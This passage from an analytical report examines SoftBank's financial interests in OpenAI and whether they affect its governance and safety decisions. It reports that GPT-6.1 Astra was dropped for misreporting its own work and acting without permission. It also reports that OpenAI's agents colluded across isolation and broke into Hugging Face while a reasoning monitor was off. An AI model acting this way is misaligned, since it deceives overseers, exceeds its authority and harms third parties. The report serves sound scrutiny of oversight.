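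These interests sometimes conflict with SoftBank's interest as a stockholder. A stockholder should want OpenAI to rent only the computing power it can use profitably, while a landlord benefits from a larger lease. Both want OpenAI's revenue to grow, since OpenAI has to pay the rent. SoftBank has already taken a $3.7 billion charge for misjudging demand. Goto said that the company had rushed to secure scarce power equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. SoftBank has not tied the charge to OpenAI's sites in particular.

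SoftBank is also an OpenAI customer. In February 2025 it said its companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, and that November SoftBank Group and OpenAI launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, to sell AI services to Japanese businesses. A customer of that size can ask for features and attention, but SoftBank would damage its own investment if it threatened to leave. Its spending also helps support the valuation of a company in which it owns 13%, so it is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from an unrelated buyer.

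Son's stated ambition goes beyond the return on these investments. SoftBank says its mission is to achieve "Artificial Super Intelligence" (ASI), AI far more capable than people, "for the advancement of humanity", with AGI as a milestone on the way. It chose OpenAI as its most important partner because it considered OpenAI the closest to AGI. When SoftBank announced the 2026 purchase, Son said the money would accelerate OpenAI's research while "advancing our own ASI strategy".

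An investor with this aim might tolerate years of losses. That would ease some of the pressure on OpenAI to profit quickly, but probably not the pressure to move fast. OpenAI's mission could sometimes mean building AGI more slowly, which seems unlikely to help SoftBank's ASI strategy.

### Others who want OpenAI to earn

OpenAI would be under heavy commercial pressure even if SoftBank had never invested. In its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing, almost four times SoftBank's total investment in the company. It has to pay for computing out of revenue or new investment, and new investors will want to see revenue. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that OpenAI also faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google and was reportedly behind its highest internal targets.

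Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than SoftBank does, and it also sells OpenAI computing. Employees hold shares too, and a higher share price helps OpenAI recruit and keep them. They have been able to sell their shares in occasional sales like the one in October 2025, but a listing would give them a regular market.

The Foundation's financial interest may matter most, since the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. At the 2026 price, its original shares were worth about $190 billion and SoftBank's about $110 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation about $19 billion and SoftBank about $11 billion. When Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, announced the recapitalization, he presented the Foundation's stake as an advantage because it would give the Foundation more to spend on its charitable work as the company grew.

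The warrant gives the Foundation another reason to want growth. For the share price to rise tenfold from its October 2025 level in 15 years, it would have to grow about 17% a year. OpenAI would then be worth over $5 trillion, and still more if it issues new shares. The price rose 46% between the recapitalization and the 2026 round, so the target is ambitious but not absurd.

The warrant could make OpenAI either more cautious or more willing to take risks. Its 15-year horizon should discourage the Foundation from chasing a quick profit that would damage trust in the company. But because the warrant is worth nothing below a threshold and a lot above it, it also rewards taking risks to get there. SoftBank has a shorter horizon because it has a large loan due in two years and interest to pay in the meantime. The Foundation has disclosed no comparable debts.

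SoftBank and OpenAI argue that capital on this scale serves the mission. SoftBank says AGI requires "massive computing power", which someone has to pay for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called SoftBank "the perfect long-term partner" for spreading AI's benefits around the world. The argument has considerable merit. A nonprofit that could not afford to train leading models would have little influence over how they were built, and investors' money can pay for safety research too. But the argument is stronger for patient capital than for borrowed capital. It also leaves open what OpenAI should do when a safer choice, such as delaying a model, would reduce revenue.

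### The prospect of a listing

If OpenAI listed its shares, it could raise money from the public, its employees could sell their shares, and SoftBank could repay its loans more easily. OpenAI has confidentially submitted listing documents, but these do not commit it to a date or to going ahead.

SoftBank can encourage OpenAI to list, but no disclosed term lets it demand a listing or choose the date. It may also not want one immediately. By November, SoftBank's share price had more than halved from its June peak. Goto said that month that it was not the time to invest aggressively, because stock markets had fallen sharply and lenders were charging riskier borrowers more. A weak market would make it harder for OpenAI to list at or above $852 billion. If OpenAI listed for much less, SoftBank would have to record a loss on its OpenAI shares, and the terms of its $10 billion August loan might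 require it to put up more cash.

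## What OpenAI has done since the recapitalization

Since the recapitalization, OpenAI has paused training and dropped a model it was about to release, both for safety reasons. This suggests that investors cannot simply order it to ship products. OpenAI has also failed to stop its AI agents from breaking into another company's computers. We know of no documented case of SoftBank trying to influence a release, a safety decision or the choice of a director.

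OpenAI's ownership structure has survived a major legal challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival AI company, wanted the court to unwind the for-profit conversion. That could have undone the ordinary shares SoftBank holds. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal. The lawsuit therefore threatens SoftBank's stake only if an appeal succeeds.

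### Models OpenAI delayed or dropped

The best evidence that the Foundation can overrule a commercial schedule came from the same trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed models at other times. He said the committee had met no pushback, according to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain (2026).

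This testimony came from the person best placed to know, although OpenAI had every reason at that trial to show that its nonprofit was in control. It is weaker evidence about investors. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. Kolter had been chair for more than a year before the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have come before SoftBank held any shares. An investor who disliked a delay would also more likely have called Sam Altman than Kolter.

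In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it also paused some of its training of new models, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed the critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

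Pausing costs investors money, but OpenAI also had business reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have quit if it hadn't. OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Freedman also expected "market pressures" to help determine how long such efforts last.

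In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it had also become more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

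If investors could force a release, they might have been tempted to force that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But its faults also made it less commercially attractive, since few businesses would want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*. By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

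The news broke on 28 September, three days before SoftBank's last $10 billion payment. SoftBank did not withhold the money in response and paid on schedule, but it had signed the contract in February, so the payment does not mean that it approved of the decision.

In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The claim is plausible given the events of August and September, but outsiders would need OpenAI's original release schedule to check it.

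### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had some warning. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on the tests involved. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public.

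The campaign argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and questions whether the company is putting its mission first in safety decisions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, and the incident was one of its reasons for the August slowdown. It has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

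Investor pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's carrying on with the test after a warning, since it gives a company a reason to hurry. But models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Although those incidents were less serious and came from configuration mistakes, they suggest that competition between AI companies, or the difficulty of containing capable agents, may explain more than any one investor does.

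The decisions also seem to have been made well below board level. Employees chose how to test the models, how closely to monitor them and when to resume. The rule that directors consider only the mission does little good if they never hear about a problem. Commercial pressure could affect this work through deadlines and workloads, even if neither SoftBank nor anyone else asked employees to take a risk.

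### Who checks the company's work

The committee can only stop what it knows about, and it has few people to investigate. It had four members in November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter published in Fortune (2025). Kolter described a broad remit, from AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage users' mental health. The members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group.

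Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in *Musk v. Altman* whether the Foundation had staff for safety research. He testified that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Overseeing a company is a different job from doing its research, even if it makes sense to keep safety researchers close to the models. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely largely on OpenAI Group's employees, many of whom own shares in the company they are reporting on.

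OpenAI Group promised the attorneys general that it would give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract is not public, so the committee may get more help than outsiders can see.

Not For Private Gain also criticizes the Frontier Governance Framework, a safety policy OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The campaign considers it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI has used since before the recapitalization to decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, the older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The newer policy also mostly excludes models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

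OpenAI replies that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer one applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI made this point when it published the newer policy. Its conduct in August supports the point, since it rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework and paused work as a result. The campaign has a stronger case on enforcement, because breaking the newer policy can bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation under California law, while promises found only in the older policy appear to be voluntary.

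Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Executives who are also responsible for revenue therefore make the first decision.

### The first year of the attorney-general agreements

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments OpenAI had made to California and Delaware:

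| Campaign's assessment | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation keeps its Class N stock; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
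| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director serving only on the Foundation's board; first public report |

The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its five "compliant" ratings carry some weight. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that no public information suggests a breach.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the Foundation its second Foundation-only director, ahead of the 28 October 2026 deadline. A board that wanted only to please investors would probably not have picked an AI safety researcher, though he has just one of eleven votes.

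It is unclear whether OpenAI met its other first-year commitment, a public report on its progress toward the mission. The agreements require a report at least once a year. The campaign took this to mean that the first was due around the anniversary, and OpenAI had published none by early September. A detailed report could show when the committee delayed models and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack.

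### Looking for SoftBank's influence

The closest thing to a known dispute over appointments is a complaint that Masayoshi Son was not given a seat on OpenAI's board. According to Gizmodo, anonymous people close to SoftBank made the complaint to Bloomberg and saw the lack of a seat as a sign that Altman treated Son as an inferior partner. It is not clear whether Son ever asked for one.

We also know of no SoftBank statement about the Hugging Face attack or GPT-6.1 Astra. Son has spoken more generally about AI's dangers and its pace. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning he gave in October 2026. He also wants AI development to speed up and expects technology and ethical guidance to solve the problems it causes, according to *Masayoshi Son* (nextbigwhat, 2026), a summary of a video interview. The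 two views are compatible if his main worry is who controls AI rather than how fast it improves.

OpenAI, by contrast, says publicly that it will advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Altman also backed a call for a slowdown in September, Axios reported. SoftBank's shares fell 13.2% on 14 September after the heads of leading American AI companies warned that development might need to slow, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). SoftBank evidently does not control what OpenAI says about the pace of AI development, though supporting a slowdown that would bind every company is easier than slowing down alone.

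The lack of any known intervention by SoftBank is weak evidence that none took place. Son can speak to Altman privately, and neither company publishes its board minutes. Even the committee's two formal requests for delays became widely known only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit. An informal request from an investor would leave much less of a record. SoftBank may also have had no need to ask, since OpenAI's employees and the Foundation already gain when the share price rises.

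One unresolved proposal could set SoftBank's interests against the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly suggested in July 2026 that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares, SoftBank's holding would lose about $5.5 billion in value at the 2026 price. If the shares came from the Foundation instead, SoftBank would lose nothing, but the Foundation's stake would fall to about 17%. The Foundation and SoftBank together would then hold too little to block the removal of a director. OpenAI has not said where the shares would come from.
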